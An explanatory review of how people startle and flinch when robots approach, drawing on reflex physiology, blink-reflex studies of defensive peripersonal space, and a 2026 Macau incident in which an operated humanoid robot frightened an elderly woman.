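# Predicting how people startle and flinch when robots approach them

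## What startle, surprise and flinching are

Much of the safety work in human–robot interaction, the study of how people and robots behave around each other, tries to forecast mostly voluntary actions, such as where someone will walk or when they will reach for a tool. But a robot that lurches, bangs or closes in quickly can also set off involuntary movements, such as shutting the eyes, raising the shoulders or jerking back an arm. These movements can cause harm, because someone who jerks their head sideways may hit a robot arm that would have missed them, and someone who recoils on a kerb may fall. Forecasting them is a different problem from forecasting a walking path and starts with physiology.

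Everyday speech often conflates startle, surprise and flinching. Startle is a fast, stereotyped protective reflex that follows a sudden, intense stimulus. Surprise is the slower response to an event that violates an expectation, and it can occur with or without a startle. A flinch is a quick protective movement of the head, trunk or a limb that may be part of a startle or come slightly after it.

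Most laboratory evidence on startle comes from loud noises, because experimenters can control them precisely. The reflex also responds to touch, sight and sudden movement of the body, but the numbers below may differ for a robot that moves silently into view.

### The startle pattern and its pathway

*The origin of smiling, laughing, and crying* (Graziano, 2022) describes films from the 1920s in which a researcher named Strauss fired a pistol behind the heads of unsuspecting psychiatric patients. Within a fraction of a second, the muscles around the patients' eyes contracted, making them blink and puckering the skin. Their cheeks bunched upward and lifted the upper lip, baring the teeth. The head moved down and forward, the shoulders lifted, the torso curved, and the hips and knees bent. The arms pulled in until the hands guarded the abdomen, or sometimes the throat or face. This posture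 is the same wherever the threat comes from.

The circuit behind the startle reflex is short. Signals from a loud sound travel from the ear to the cochlear nucleus, the first relay for hearing, and then to a cluster of giant neurons in the pons, part of the brainstem. Those neurons drive the spinal cord through the reticulospinal tract, a pathway that also helps control posture and walking. Signals from hearing, balance and touch probably add together in the same cluster, according to *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions*. If so, a robot that clanks as it bumps someone could startle them even if neither the clank nor the bump would have done so alone.

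How suddenly a stimulus begins matters as much as how strong it is. *In the Blink of an Eye*, a paper on fear and the startle blink, reports that laboratories typically use sounds that reach full volume in under 10 milliseconds (ms), and that a sound of only 60 decibels, about the level of conversation, can be enough to cause a startle if its onset is nearly instantaneous. A robot therefore does not have to be loud to startle people, though a gradual onset should make startling them less likely.

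In the startle reflex, the eyelid responds first, and the response then spreads outward from the brainstem. *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders*, a 2022 clinical review, gives typical response times for the eyelid and neck. In *Evidence for Increased High Alpha Intermuscular Coherence* (2026), Holliger, Zipser‐Mohammadzada and colleagues played 120-decibel tones from a loudspeaker 30 centimetres behind the heads of ten seated volunteers and measured responses in the neck, shoulder and upper arm. *Comparison of the reticulospinal drive to lumbar erector spinae muscles* (2025) covers the lower back.

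| Muscle | *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders* | Holliger and colleagues | *Comparison of the reticulospinal drive to lumbar erector spinae muscles* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eyelid | 30–40 ms | – | – |
| Neck | 58 ms (range 40–136) | 59 ms | 72 ms |
| Shoulder | – | 71 ms | 98 ms |
| Upper arm (biceps) | – | 76 ms | – |
| Lower back | – | – | 105 ms |

These times mark when electrodes first detect muscle activity. The eyelid closes only 10–12 ms after its muscle becomes active, and the head and trunk presumably take longer to move because they are much heavier. Graziano puts the start of the eye response at 5 ms, but that is hard to reconcile with the clinical recordings, and 30–40 ms is the safer figure for people.

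Strauss's full-body crouch is also the extreme case. The clinical review cites a study in which the response stopped at the neck in a third of people and reached the legs in only a small proportion. In the experiment by Holliger and colleagues, 34% of the tones produced a startle in the neck and about 6% produced one in the biceps. *Involvement of the reticulospinal system in the control of locomotion* (2026) reports that loud sounds set off a neck startle only 9% of the time when people were moving their ankles or walking. So a predictor has to output something like a probability for each part of the body. That probability also depends on posture, since people startle more often when standing than when sitting.

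Sources differ on whether a startle makes a fall more likely. The clinical review interprets the crouch as a stance with maximum stability, which would suggest that it doesn't. According to *Evidence for Startle Effects due to Externally Induced Lower Limb Movements*, however, a sudden, unexpected movement of the body, such as a slip, can provoke an unwanted motor response that contributes to a fall if the person fails to counteract it. Both could be true, depending on what the person's feet were doing at the time. The purpose of the human startle reflex, if it has one, remains speculative, according to Physiology News, a magazine for physiologists.

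The first burst of muscle activity ends within about 400 ms. After a lull of roughly 250–300 ms, the person turns towards the source and adjusts posture. This second response, which Pavlov called the "What is it?" reflex, is far more variable than the first and can last 3 to 10 seconds or more. Sweating, blood pressure, pupil size and heart rate change during and after it.

### The slower system that guards the space near the body

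A second defensive system, which runs through the cerebral cortex (the brain's outer layer), does take account of where the threat is. Graziano and others learned how it works mainly by studying macaque monkeys. Some cortical neurons respond both to a touch on one patch of skin and to an object approaching that patch. For example, a neuron might respond to a touch on the left cheek and to anything looming within about 20 centimetres of it. Together, many of these neurons cover the space from the skin out to about a metre, most densely close to the body and around the face and hands. The region in which stimuli evoke stronger protective reactions is called defensive peripersonal space. Researchers have mapped it in humans by measuring the blink that follows an electric shock to the hand.

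To find out what the neurons do, the experimenters stimulated them with small electrical currents. Stimulating a cluster tuned to the left cheek made the monkey shut its eyes (the left one fastest), turn its head sharply to the right, raise its shoulders and swing its left arm up to shield the left side of its head. Weaker currents produced only a squint. When the researchers temporarily silenced the neurons, defensive movements shrank, but the same muscles worked normally in other actions. This shows that the neurons help produce natural defensive movements and do not merely sit near the muscles' control centres.

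Graziano gives this system a latency of about 30 ms, similar to that of a startle blink, but the stimulation experiments measure latency from when the current reaches the cortex. The reaction to an approaching robot must take longer, because the signal first has to pass through the eye and the visual system.

The direction of a person's movement may be more useful to a robot than its speed. If a robot arm approaches someone's left cheek, their head should move right, away from the robot, and their left hand should rise on the same side as the robot. A planner that assumes people always recoil from danger will mispredict the hand's movement.

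### Surprise, freezing and lasting fear

A robot can surprise people without making a loud noise, by stopping for no visible reason or by failing to stop when everyone expected it to. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025), a study on piloting, summarizes the main findings on surprise and startle. Surprise pulls attention to the unexpected event and interrupts whatever the person was doing. In one experiment, the interruption lasted almost a second in 78% of participants. In another, surprise slowed reactions by up to 700 ms. Startle also disrupts performance. People track a moving target badly for about 2 seconds afterwards and can take 10 seconds to recover, and they can be worse at matching visual patterns for as long as 31 seconds.

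Startle and surprise both raise skin conductance, but the heart tends to speed up after a startle and slow down after a surprise. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on heart, blood-flow, breathing and skin signals from 34 people playing a simplified cockpit game. Half had heard a 100-decibel noise, and the other half had seen the display suddenly switch to reverse video. The classifier told the groups apart with 85.7% accuracy. This result is encouraging but tentative, because each test set held only about seven events. The classifier may also have partly learned the difference between hearing a noise and seeing a display change. It did best with 10 seconds of data, which suits a system that checks on people afterwards better than one that has to brake in time.

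Freezing, in which a threatened animal stops moving, would create the opposite problem for a robot that expects people to get out of its way. The evidence in humans is unsettled, so it would be premature to build a robot's behaviour around freezing. *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing* (Koppold, 2026) reports that results vary across studies, possibly because their tasks and methods differ so much.

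Fear lasts longer than any of these reactions. Nelson (2015) describes a common proposal that fear is a response to predictable threats and anxiety a response to unpredictable ones. Either state can last as long as the robot is in the room, and it matters here mainly because it changes how strongly the person startles.

People seem able to strengthen or weaken the startle reflex a little through their emotional state, but not to prevent it. Ekman, Friesen and Simons (1985), in *Is the Startle Reaction an Emotion?*, fired a blank pistol near volunteers, with and without warning. They also asked the volunteers to suppress the startle, and to fake one when there was no shot. After measuring the movements of individual facial muscles, they concluded that startle is a reflex and not an emotion. Lissek, Orme and colleagues (2007) cite experiments in which instructions to enhance or suppress an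 emotional response made the accompanying startle larger or smaller. People have much more choice over the later acts (stepping back, shouting, pushing the robot away), and the orienting response is somewhere in between.

### What makes the reflex stronger or weaker

People's reactions to the same bang can range from a leap to barely a blink. Graziano notes that a calm person may only tighten slightly around the eyes, while stress spreads the reaction to the face and then the body.

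Fear can strengthen the startle response even when it comes only from words. *Verbal threat learning does not spare loved ones* (2021) reports an experiment in which people were told which faces signalled a possible electric shock and which meant safety. They then looked at photographs of the faces, and a startling stimulus made them blink. With photographs of people they loved, the average blink score was 50.8 under safety and 53.6 or 55.0 under threat. The difference was modest compared with the variation between individuals (standard deviations of about 4 to 6 points), but it was highly consistent. Strangers' faces produced the same increase. Psychologists call this effect fear-potentiated startle. If it also happens with robots, someone who has just read about a robot injuring a worker should startle more at the next robot they encounter, and being fond of that robot may not prevent this.

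Repetition weakens the startle response, an effect called habituation. In an experiment by Holliger and colleagues, volunteers heard four blocks of ten tones. In the first block, 56.4% of the tones produced a startle in the neck, and this fell to 40.0%, 26.0% and 13.0% in the next three. The biceps response fell from 14.5% to 2.0%. The blink fades far less, so a person who no longer jumps may still shut their eyes each time.

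But those tones came 15 to 30 seconds apart. Researchers who want to avoid habituation leave as much as 20 minutes between sounds, and a pedestrian may go weeks between robots. A company that tests its robot on its own staff will therefore probably underestimate how strongly strangers react.

Fear and habituation can also affect startle at the same time. *Reversing Threat to Safety* (2019) found that blinks were larger under threat and became much smaller from the first block of trials to the second. The threat effect shrank over the same period but did not vanish. A predictor based only on the number of past encounters would miss this remaining effect of fear.

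The third influence is prepulse inhibition, in which a weak stimulus just before a strong one reduces the startle. Hoffman (1995), in *Attentional factors in the elicitation and inhibition of the startle reflex*, found that a flash of light beforehand reduced the blink caused by a tap between the eyebrows. Versace, Campostrini and colleagues (2021), in *Prepulse inhibition vs cognitive modulation of the hand-blink reflex*, made 14 volunteers blink by giving them a strong shock to the wrist while the hand was 10 centimetres from the face. A barely perceptible pulse to a finger of the other hand 100 ms earlier reduced the blink to 30–39% of its usual size, depending on where that other hand was.

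These experiments don't show that robots should beep before they move, because the warning in them comes only a fraction of a second ahead, too late for anyone to think about it, and acts within the brainstem. A beep two seconds ahead would have to work by changing what people expect, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Advance knowledge of upcoming startle stimulus does not inhibit the startle reflex* reports that knowing a loud sound was coming did not weaken the startle of people who were waiting to respond to a signal. But when volunteers in a study by Versace and colleagues triggered the wrist shock themselves, the blink fell to about 40% of its normal size. Control over the timing may reduce startle more than a warning does, which would favour robots that wait for the person to start the movement.

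If someone has already prepared a movement, a startling sound can release it early. Holliger and colleagues asked 16 people to raise their feet as fast as possible at a signal. They took 175 ms when the signal was moderate and 105 ms when it was startlingly loud. A person ready to take a cup from a robot might respond to a sudden noise by reaching forward quickly instead of recoiling, so predicting the startle requires some estimate of what the person was about to do.

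### Why a robot has to predict the reaction

A robot that brakes when it detects a flinch keeps moving for some time after the flinch begins. If it moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to detect the flinch and command the brakes, and then slows at a constant rate *a*, it stops after a time *t* + *v*/*a* and travels a distance *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A robot that brakes when it detects a flinch cannot prevent the startle, because the reflex has already begun. For example, a robot might be moving at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, with a camera that records an image every 33 ms (30 a second). A reasonable allowance for capturing a few images, recognising the movement and sending the command to brake is 100 ms. If the robot brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops 300 ms after the flinch becomes visible and covers another 20 centimetres. The neck muscles fire about 60 ms after the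 stimulus and the head moves a little later, so the robot stops some 400 ms after the stimulus, when the first burst of the startle is nearly over. At a quarter of the speed, the same robot would stop in 150 ms and cover about 3 centimetres.

These figures are only illustrative. A light arm can stop faster, and a walking humanoid that halts in mid-stride may fall over. A more basic problem is that the robot's own movement often triggers the flinch. Braking once the flinch is visible can reduce the consequences but cannot prevent the flinch, and a very abrupt stop might surprise the person again.

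A robot plans its next movement before anyone nearby sees or hears it, so it can estimate the likely reaction and choose a slower approach or a wider path. Watching the person afterwards is still worthwhile, because the orienting response lasts for seconds and a robot can easily give someone that long to recover.

### Three kinds of evidence

To make such estimates, a robot needs data on how people react, which studies collect in different ways. Some record deliberate actions, such as pressing a button to stop the robot or stepping aside. In others, people rate their fear or comfort, usually afterwards. The rest measure bodily signals, such as muscle activity, skin conductance, heart rate or movement on video. Deliberate actions and ratings are easy to collect and show what people will accept, but they don't directly show whether someone jerked their head in the first tenth of a second.

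People's ratings of their feelings can differ from their physical responses. In *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material*, people who tried to suppress their feelings during an upsetting film reported somewhat less fear than the other participants, but their skin conductance and heart rate during the film were no different. Someone may therefore sincerely tell a researcher that a robot did not bother them, even though it aroused them physiologically.

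Bodily signals also differ in what they measure. Koppold explains that skin conductance mainly reflects the sympathetic nervous system, which raises arousal, whereas the size of the startle blink also reflects whether the person finds the situation pleasant or threatening. Skin conductance is slow to respond, rising during or after the orienting response, when the quickest movements are already over. A high reading does not indicate whether the person moved.

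## A woman startled by a humanoid robot in Macau

At about 9 p.m. on 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies was looking at her phone on a street in Macau, China, when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. The robot had not touched her, but she felt unwell and went to hospital. A person was operating the robot, so this was not a failure of an autonomous system. The incident is still a good test case for predicting startle, because she had not volunteered to encounter a robot and was not paying attention to it.

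The evidence consists of police statements, the owner's remarks to reporters and a 16-second video of the argument that followed the encounter. It shows that the woman chose to shout once she was frightened, but not whether she jumped or flinched when she first saw the robot. Nobody recorded her muscle activity or skin conductance.

### What the police and the owner said

Lusa, the Portuguese news agency, gives the fullest version of the police statement in its report *Macau* (2026). Officers went to a street in Patane, a neighbourhood in the north of the city, after someone reported that a woman needed help. They concluded that she had been using her phone and "was startled to realise that there was a robot behind her". She had no injuries but said she felt ill, and was later discharged from hospital.

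Police gave a more detailed account in the Macau Daily Times article *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*. The woman had paused in a narrow pedestrian lane to check her phone, and the robot stopped behind her. When she suddenly turned, its lights alarmed her.

The robot belonged to the Study Hard Education Centre, a tutoring business. Towin Mak, a representative of the centre, told the public broadcaster TDM that the robot had stopped because it could not pass the woman on the path. CW Pakistan adds that he said the robot had come close to her unintentionally, and not because of a malfunction. The robot had been leaving the area at the time, according to Asianet Newsable. IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* (2026) reports that the centre's head, Mak Kin Choi, went with the woman to the hospital and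 took her home in the early hours. The centre also apologised.

Several outlets identify the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, while Lusa says only that it was similar to Unitree's robots. A G1 is 127 centimetres tall, weighs 35 kilograms and walks at up to 2 metres per second. It carries depth cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The centre told reporters that its robot could avoid obstacles, that it was using both programmed movement and remote control, and that staff were supervising it. The accounts don't make clear whether the software or the operator stopped the robot behind the woman.

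### Where the accounts differ

The most important disagreement between the accounts is whether the robot followed her. The Online Citizen's *Elderly woman taken to hospital after being frightened by humanoid robot* (2026), an early account based on social media, says it reportedly did. Audacy's *Police detain humanoid robot after it frightens elderly woman* says she was looking at her phone while walking, with the robot "following close behind her", but then gives the centre's explanation that the robot had stopped and was waiting for her to move. Asianet Newsable reports that she believed it was following her.

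The police version is more credible than the early one, which also puts the incident in late February and on a different street. But police arrived after the event, and the centre had an obvious interest in describing the robot as patiently waiting. The accounts may not conflict much. A robot going the same way as a pedestrian along a narrow lane will be behind her for a while, whether or not anyone meant it to follow her, and the woman would have found it hard to tell the difference. Mok's statement in *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau* that the robot "abruptly appeared behind her" probably describes her experience accurately, even if the robot had walked up slowly and stopped.

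The accounts also differ on whether the centre was testing the robot or promoting itself. Police told Lusa that the centre was using the robot for promotional activities, but the operator, a local man in his fifties, told them he was testing it for future promotions. Both could be true, since IBTimes UK reports that the centre had scheduled three promotional activities that week, including one in Patane that night. If the robot was on its way home from an event, it was now meeting people who had not come to see it.

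In the video, the robot raises its arms while the woman shouts at it, and many viewers took this as surrender or apology. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026) says that it "waved its metallic arms at her", which sounds less apologetic. Asianet Newsable describes the robot raising its arms repeatedly as the woman waved her bag. No account quotes the operator on the gesture. He may have triggered it, or it may have been part of a programmed routine, but nothing supports the idea that the robot had understood her. Moving a robot's limbs close to someone who is already frightened seems likely to make things worse.

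It is also unclear what made her ill. She shouted "You're making my heart race!", which suggests strong arousal, but she was in an angry argument in front of a crowd, which could also have raised her heart rate. A second article in the Macau Daily Times says that she felt unwell after the confrontation, whereas the police account links the illness to seeing the lights. No published diagnosis settles the matter. The robot's presence led to both the fright and the argument, so the incident still counts as harm without contact, but it is weak evidence that a startle alone can put someone in hospital.

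### The police response and the rules

Video shows an officer walking the robot away with a hand on its shoulder, and social media users joked that police had arrested it. Police told reporters that they "did not seize" it. According to Lusa, officers took the robot away to prevent further incidents, and Mok reports that they returned it to its operator nearby. Police told the operator to be "aware of his surroundings" in future to avoid endangering or frightening people. They filed no charges, and the woman made no complaint.

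Police did not name any rule that the operator had broken. IBTimes UK notes that Macau had no law specifically on humanoid robots in public places. Two members of its legislature, Chao Ka Chon and Kou Ngon Seng, argued on 19 March that the incident showed that existing rules were inadequate. Their statement, *把握具身智能發展機遇 強化人型機械人安全監管 規範社區應用場景* (2026), proposed limits on where and how fast such robots may move, a mandatory emergency stop, and a ban on disorderly activity in crowded areas or at peak times. They also wanted operators to register their robots, insure them against harm to others, and notify the authorities or seek permission before promotional events, much as drone operators do.

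Most of these measures would have made little difference to the woman. The robot was standing still when she saw it, so a speed limit or an emergency stop would not have helped. Insurance might have compensated her afterwards. A limit on where robots may walk could have worked if it had kept this one out of lanes too narrow for it to pass people. The statement also called for a ban on any operation or display that frightens the public. This comes closest to addressing the harm, but an operator can only comply by predicting who will be frightened.

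The government did not move quickly. In April the legal affairs bureau answered another legislator's question in *關於立法會梁鴻細議員書面質詢的答覆* (2026), saying only that its work on AI rules in general would draw on the experience of mainland China and other places. *Coutinho seeks clear definition of rights and duties of robots* (Marques, 2026) reported that in late June the legislator José Pereira Coutinho was still asking for AI legislation and a legal definition of a robot.

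### What a predictor would have needed to know

The robot came up behind a stationary woman and stopped without hitting her. A system that scores its own behaviour by counting collisions, the usual measure of robot safety, would have recorded the encounter as a success.

A predictor based only on the robot's motion would have done no better. If the police sequence is right, the robot was standing still when the woman reacted. When she turned round, her view changed in perhaps half a second from an apparently empty lane to a lit machine at close range. Startle depends heavily on how abruptly a stimulus begins, and here the woman's own movement set the timing. So the predictor has to estimate what she can see and hear, and how that will change when she next moves her head.

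Her attention is the most useful thing to estimate. A robot that sees only the back of someone's head can infer that the person is not looking at it, and a bent neck or the glow of a phone would strengthen that inference. It is harder to judge whether she had noticed the robot earlier and then looked away. At its top speed a G1 covers 10 metres in 5 seconds, so someone who glances back at an empty lane and returns to her phone could have a robot close behind her moments later. The walking speed of the robot in Macau is not public. The safe assumption is that a person is unaware of the robot until they have visibly looked at it.

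The approach from behind also made the timing unpredictable. A robot in front of someone comes into view gradually, but one behind them appears whenever they happen to turn. The longer it stands close behind them, the more likely they are to turn while it is there, so waiting at arm's length does not reduce the risk. If the lane was too narrow for the robot to pass, it could still have stopped several metres back, where it would have looked smaller and further away when she turned round. None of the accounts gives the distance between them.

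Sound might have warned her. Asianet Newsable calls the robot silent, but there are no measurements of its footsteps, its motors or the street noise. To predict whether she had heard it, the robot would need to compare its noise with the background noise at her position and allow for hearing loss, which is common at her age. A spoken warning from directly behind her could have startled her as much as the lights did. The same words, starting softly from 10 metres away, would probably have startled her less, though they might still have surprised her.

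At night, the robot's lights help people who are facing it see it from a distance, which should prevent some startles. They give little or no warning to someone facing away, and they make the sight more intense when she turns. Predicting whether the lights helped would require knowing how bright the lane was and which way she was facing. Dimming them behind an unaware person might make the robot less startling when she turns, but it would also make it harder for everyone else to see.

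Age and health affect the consequences of a startle as much as the reaction itself. A jump that would be harmless for a healthy 25-year-old could leave a frail person with a broken hip. A robot can estimate age from posture and gait, but it cannot see a heart condition, and whether this woman had one is not recorded in any account. Nor can it see whether someone is already uneasy on a dark street, which would probably make them startle more because fear strengthens the reflex. The robot would do better to assume that any stranger may be vulnerable than to try to work out who is.

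Finally, the predictor would need an estimate of whether she expected a robot. It could make one from a map and a clock, without any sensor. A pedestrian at a technology fair has probably already seen several robots, while someone outside an apartment building at 9 p.m. has no reason to think one is behind her.

The operator could have supplied most of this information. If he could see the woman, he could see that she was on her phone and that the lane was narrow, and he presumably knew that his robot was an unusual sight there. Remote control, which is often described as the safe alternative to autonomy, didn't prevent this incident, perhaps because he was concentrating on the robot's movement, which he said he was testing.

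### Why earlier approval says little

The centre said that its demonstrations had previously been well received. According to IBTimes UK, the centre had been taking the robot around Macau for six months, including to the Ruins of St Paul's, a major tourist site, and the Patane encounter was the first to involve police. But most people at a demonstration see the robot from a distance, decide whether to go closer, and can leave if they dislike it. An operator can learn from their approval how people react when they have had time to decide, but the woman in Patane had no such time.

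The overall rate of bad reactions at a demonstration can hide a much higher risk to people who don't see the robot coming. Suppose that 1% of people who have seen the robot coming react badly, and that 20% of people who have not seen it do. If only 2% of the people at a demonstration are unaware of the robot, the overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. If the operator then walks the robot up behind a person looking at her phone, the risk is 20%, about 14 times the overall rate. These percentages are invented, since nobody has published real ones for this robot, but any large gap between the two groups would have the same effect.

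More months of demonstrations would not fix this, because only encounters with unaware people show how unaware people react, and there may have been very few. Even if the robot had come up behind 20 of them without a bad reaction, the true rate of bad reactions could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Someone who flinched and then laughed and took a photograph would also probably count as a "positive response".

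### Other cases of harm without contact

Few documented cases resemble this one, which Lusa describes as the first recorded incident between humans and a robot in Macau. The nearest parallel is from November 2026, when a hospital in Nanjing installed a lifelike robot with long black hair and a drooping head to answer patients' questions. *귀신인 줄 알고 기절할 뻔* (서, 2026), a South Korean news report, says a visitor posted that the robot had nearly frightened them into fainting. *医院机器人“吓飞”患者，智慧医疗别只顾着炫科技* (2026), from a Beijing newspaper, reports that the hospital withdrew it after several patients complained that it looked terrifying. But the complaints were about the robot's appearance and posture, not about it approaching anyone, and the reports mention fright but no illness.

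The better-known injuries from humanoid robots in China involve contact:

- A five-year-old girl lost four teeth when a robot struck her, according to RTP's *Menina de cinco anos perde quatro dentes após ser atingida por robô* (2026). She had been watching it perform, and the venue said that the operator had misjudged the distance, as 陳 (2026), in *機器人暴走失控！ 女童遭「飛踢踹臉」慘斷4顆牙*, reported.
- A robot kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial arts show in Xinjiang, without seriously injuring him, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (2026).
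- A robot collided with an elderly spectator at a demonstration in Chengdu and injured them, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026).

These injuries happened at performances, where people knew a robot was there. After the Xinjiang case, some commentators proposed a buffer zone around the stage, which would address such injuries directly but would be much harder to keep around a robot walking home through a residential lane.

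The shortage of reported cases like the one in Macau is only weak evidence that such harm is rare. Harm from being startled is easier to miss than a kick at a public show, which has witnesses and an obvious cause. If someone steps back from a robot and twists an ankle, the hospital may record only a fall, and a person who feels faint and goes home leaves no record. The Macau incident became known largely because somebody filmed the argument.

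## A reflex that maps the space the body defends

Even if we knew the exact distance between the woman in Macau and the robot behind her, we would still need a rule relating position to strength of reaction to predict how strongly she would react. The most precise rule of this kind comes from physiologists' measurements of blinks, which they have used to map defensive peripersonal space around the face. A strong electrical pulse at the wrist makes many people blink, and they blink harder when the hand is near the face.

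The map has a definite shape and a short formula, so a robot could easily compute it. It is less clear whether a robot should, because people in these experiments blink in response to a shock to their own hand, not to an approaching machine.

### Measuring the blink

Physiologists call the response the hand-blink reflex. To produce it, they stimulate the median nerve at the wrist with a 0.2 ms pulse of current through the skin. Electrodes near the eyes record the muscle that closes the eyelids, which becomes active about 45 ms after the pulse. The area under the recorded curve gives the size of the blink. The physiologists leave about 30 seconds between pulses so that the reflex does not habituate.

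A pulse at the wrist isolates the effect of distance better than a loud sound does. A loudspeaker close to the face is also louder at the ear, so the effects of distance and volume are hard to separate. The pulse is equally strong wherever the hand is, so a change in the blink has to come from how the nervous system treats the hand's position. The circuit that produces the blink lies entirely in the brainstem, but the cortex raises or lowers its sensitivity beforehand.

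In their experiment on warning pulses and self-triggered shocks, Versace and colleagues also measured how hand position affects the blink. The volunteers held the stimulated hand either in front of the face or down by their side. When the hand was near the face, the blink began about 3 ms sooner, and its average area was 40% larger at the eye on the side of the stimulated hand and 54% larger at the other eye. The increase in size is worth knowing about when predicting reactions to a robot, but the 3 ms difference is too small to be useful.

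Holding a hand in front of the face takes effort, and effort also strengthens reflexes. To measure this, Bufacchi, Ponticelli and colleagues asked 14 people to hold a 1-kilogram weight just above a table, about 60 centimetres from the face (*Muscular effort increases hand-blink reflex magnitude*, 2019). The effort enlarged the blink, but by less than bringing the hand up to the face did. Because the weight put roughly seven times as much load on the shoulder, effort probably explains only a small part of why the blink is larger when the hand is near the face.

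Studies report that 20–50% of volunteers give no usable blink, and researchers usually exclude these people. Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Approach to Quantify Nocifensive Blink Reflex Responsiveness*, ran two experiments without this screening and found no sign of a gap between people who respond and people who don't. Some blinked at 5 milliamps, while others did not blink clearly at 99. Because of the screening, the maps describe people who blink readily. Their shape probably holds for everyone else too, but a robot can't use them to predict how strongly a particular stranger will react. Asking people how anxious they generally are would not help much either, since anxiety did not predict how often participants blinked.

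### The geometric model

Bufacchi, Liang and colleagues (2015), in *A geometric model of defensive peripersonal space*, combined six experiments, with 7 to 15 people in each, to work out the shape of the defended space. The volunteers held the stimulated hand in these positions:

- in front of the face, 4, 20, 40 and 60 centimetres from the eyes
- along a horizontal line 4 centimetres in front of the nose, at the midline and 12 and 24 centimetres to either side
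- along a vertical line in the same plane, at eye level and 12 and 24 centimetres above and below it
- in front of, beside and behind the head, with the head turned 90 degrees in some of the trials.

One experiment repeated five of these positions in a single group, which let the researchers put all the results on the same scale.

The model starts from a guess about what a blink is for. A threat appears at some point and immediately flies off in a straight line in a random direction. Blinking reduces the damage if it hits, but blinking also has a cost, since it leaves the person more exposed to other dangers. The blink should therefore grow as a hit becomes more likely. The chance of a hit is

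*P* = Ω / 4π

where Ω is the solid angle of the defended area as seen from the threat (how much of the threat's surroundings the area fills) and 4π is the solid angle of all directions together. *P* is simply the share of directions that end in a hit. The size of the blink is then

*S* = *aP* + *b*

where *b* is the blink when there is no chance of a hit and *a* sets how steeply it grows. The researchers chose *a* and *b* to fit the data, along with a third number that bends the random directions downwards to allow for gravity. Because their statistical test needed evenly spread data, they fitted the fourth root of the measured area. Doubling *P* therefore does not double the blink.

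A rough calculation shows how quickly *P* falls with distance. If the face is a flat disc with a radius of 9 centimetres and the threat is *d* centimetres straight ahead, then, ignoring gravity, *P* = ½(1 − *d*/√(*d*² + 81)). This gives 30% at 4 centimetres, 4% at 20, 1.2% at 40 and 0.6% at 60. The measured blinks fit this pattern, since they differed between every pair of distances except 40 and 60 centimetres.

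The value of Ω depends on which part of the body the blink defends, so the researchers tried four possibilities. A lower misfit score means a better fit, and a score above 1.85 (a *p*-value below 0.05) means that the model is rejected.

| Defended area | Shape in the model | Misfit score | *p* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole head | Ellipsoid | 7.60 | below 0.0001 | Rejected |
| Face | Half-ellipsoid | 0.18 | 0.37 | Accepted |
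| Upper half of the face | Quarter-ellipsoid | 1.94 | 0.044 | Rejected |
| Eyes | Two small half-ellipsoids | 0.85 | 0.18 | Accepted |

The face model was accepted, but the defended area could still be the eyes. The two models differ mainly at the bridge of the nose, where placing a stimulated wrist is hardly practical. Acceptance also means only that the data did not contradict the model, and the model of the upper half of the face failed by a small margin. The evidence against the whole head is much stronger. A hand directly behind the head is very close to it, yet it produced a smaller blink than a hand in front and no larger a blink than a hand at the side.

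The defended space also turns with the face. When people kept the hand still and turned their head away from it, the blink shrank. When the hand was in the same place relative to the face, the blink was about the same whichever way the head pointed. A robot using this map would have to track which way someone is facing, not just the position of their body. In Macau, the defended space would have turned towards the robot as the woman did, although the robot may well have been too far away for this to matter.

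Shutting the eyes does nothing to protect the back of the head, so the blink is a poor guide to how much people care about what is behind them. Sounds affect the sense of touch more strongly behind the body than in front of it, perhaps because people have to rely on hearing to detect things behind them. Cocchini, Müllensiefen and colleagues (2023), in *Back and front peripersonal space*, note that researchers know very little about how people represent the space behind them. This makes it harder to design robots that follow pedestrians.

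The best-fitting space reaches further above the face than below it. Bufacchi and Iannetti (2016), in *Gravitational cues modulate the shape of defensive peripersonal space*, tested whether gravity was the reason by having people lie down. When they lay on their left side, the space grew on their right, which was now the upper side. But a model in which the space always extends upwards fitted about as well as one in which it moves with the head, so the truth is probably a mixture of the two. The upward bulge was also smaller than in the earlier study, possibly because the experimenters held up the volunteers' arms for them. A robot could reasonably avoid passing objects over someone's head, but there is too little evidence to say how much worse that is than passing them below the chin.

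### When the threat is moving

In *The blink reflex magnitude is continuously adjusted*, Wallwork, Talbot and colleagues (2016) asked 20 people to swing a hand steadily towards and away from the face, taking about 2 seconds each way. A position sensor triggered the pulse when the wrist was roughly 40 or 13 centimetres from the face. When the hand was moving away, the blink was larger at 13 centimetres than at 40, as usual. When it was moving towards the face, the blink was already about as large at 40 centimetres as at 13.

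A very similar experiment, *Dynamic shaping of the defensive peripersonal space through predictive motor mechanisms* (2017), found instead that a hand close to the face enlarged the blink only if it was approaching. In their paper on muscular effort, Bufacchi and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Wallwork and colleagues to the timing of the pulses, which people could predict in one experiment but not the other. If a robot is backing away at close range, Wallwork and colleagues' results imply that the person stays on guard, while the 2017 results imply that they relax. Both experiments found that approach can produce a larger blink than retreat from the same position.

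In these experiments, people moved their own hand and knew where it was going. Somervail, Bufacchi and colleagues (*Movement of environmental threats modifies the relevance of the defensive eye-blink*, 2019) came closer to a robot's approach by firing virtual arrows at people's faces. The pulse still went to the wrist, but the arrows were separate objects that people could only see. With 20 volunteers facing a single tower, the arrows enlarged the blink when the hand was at a middle distance, but not when it was very near or far.

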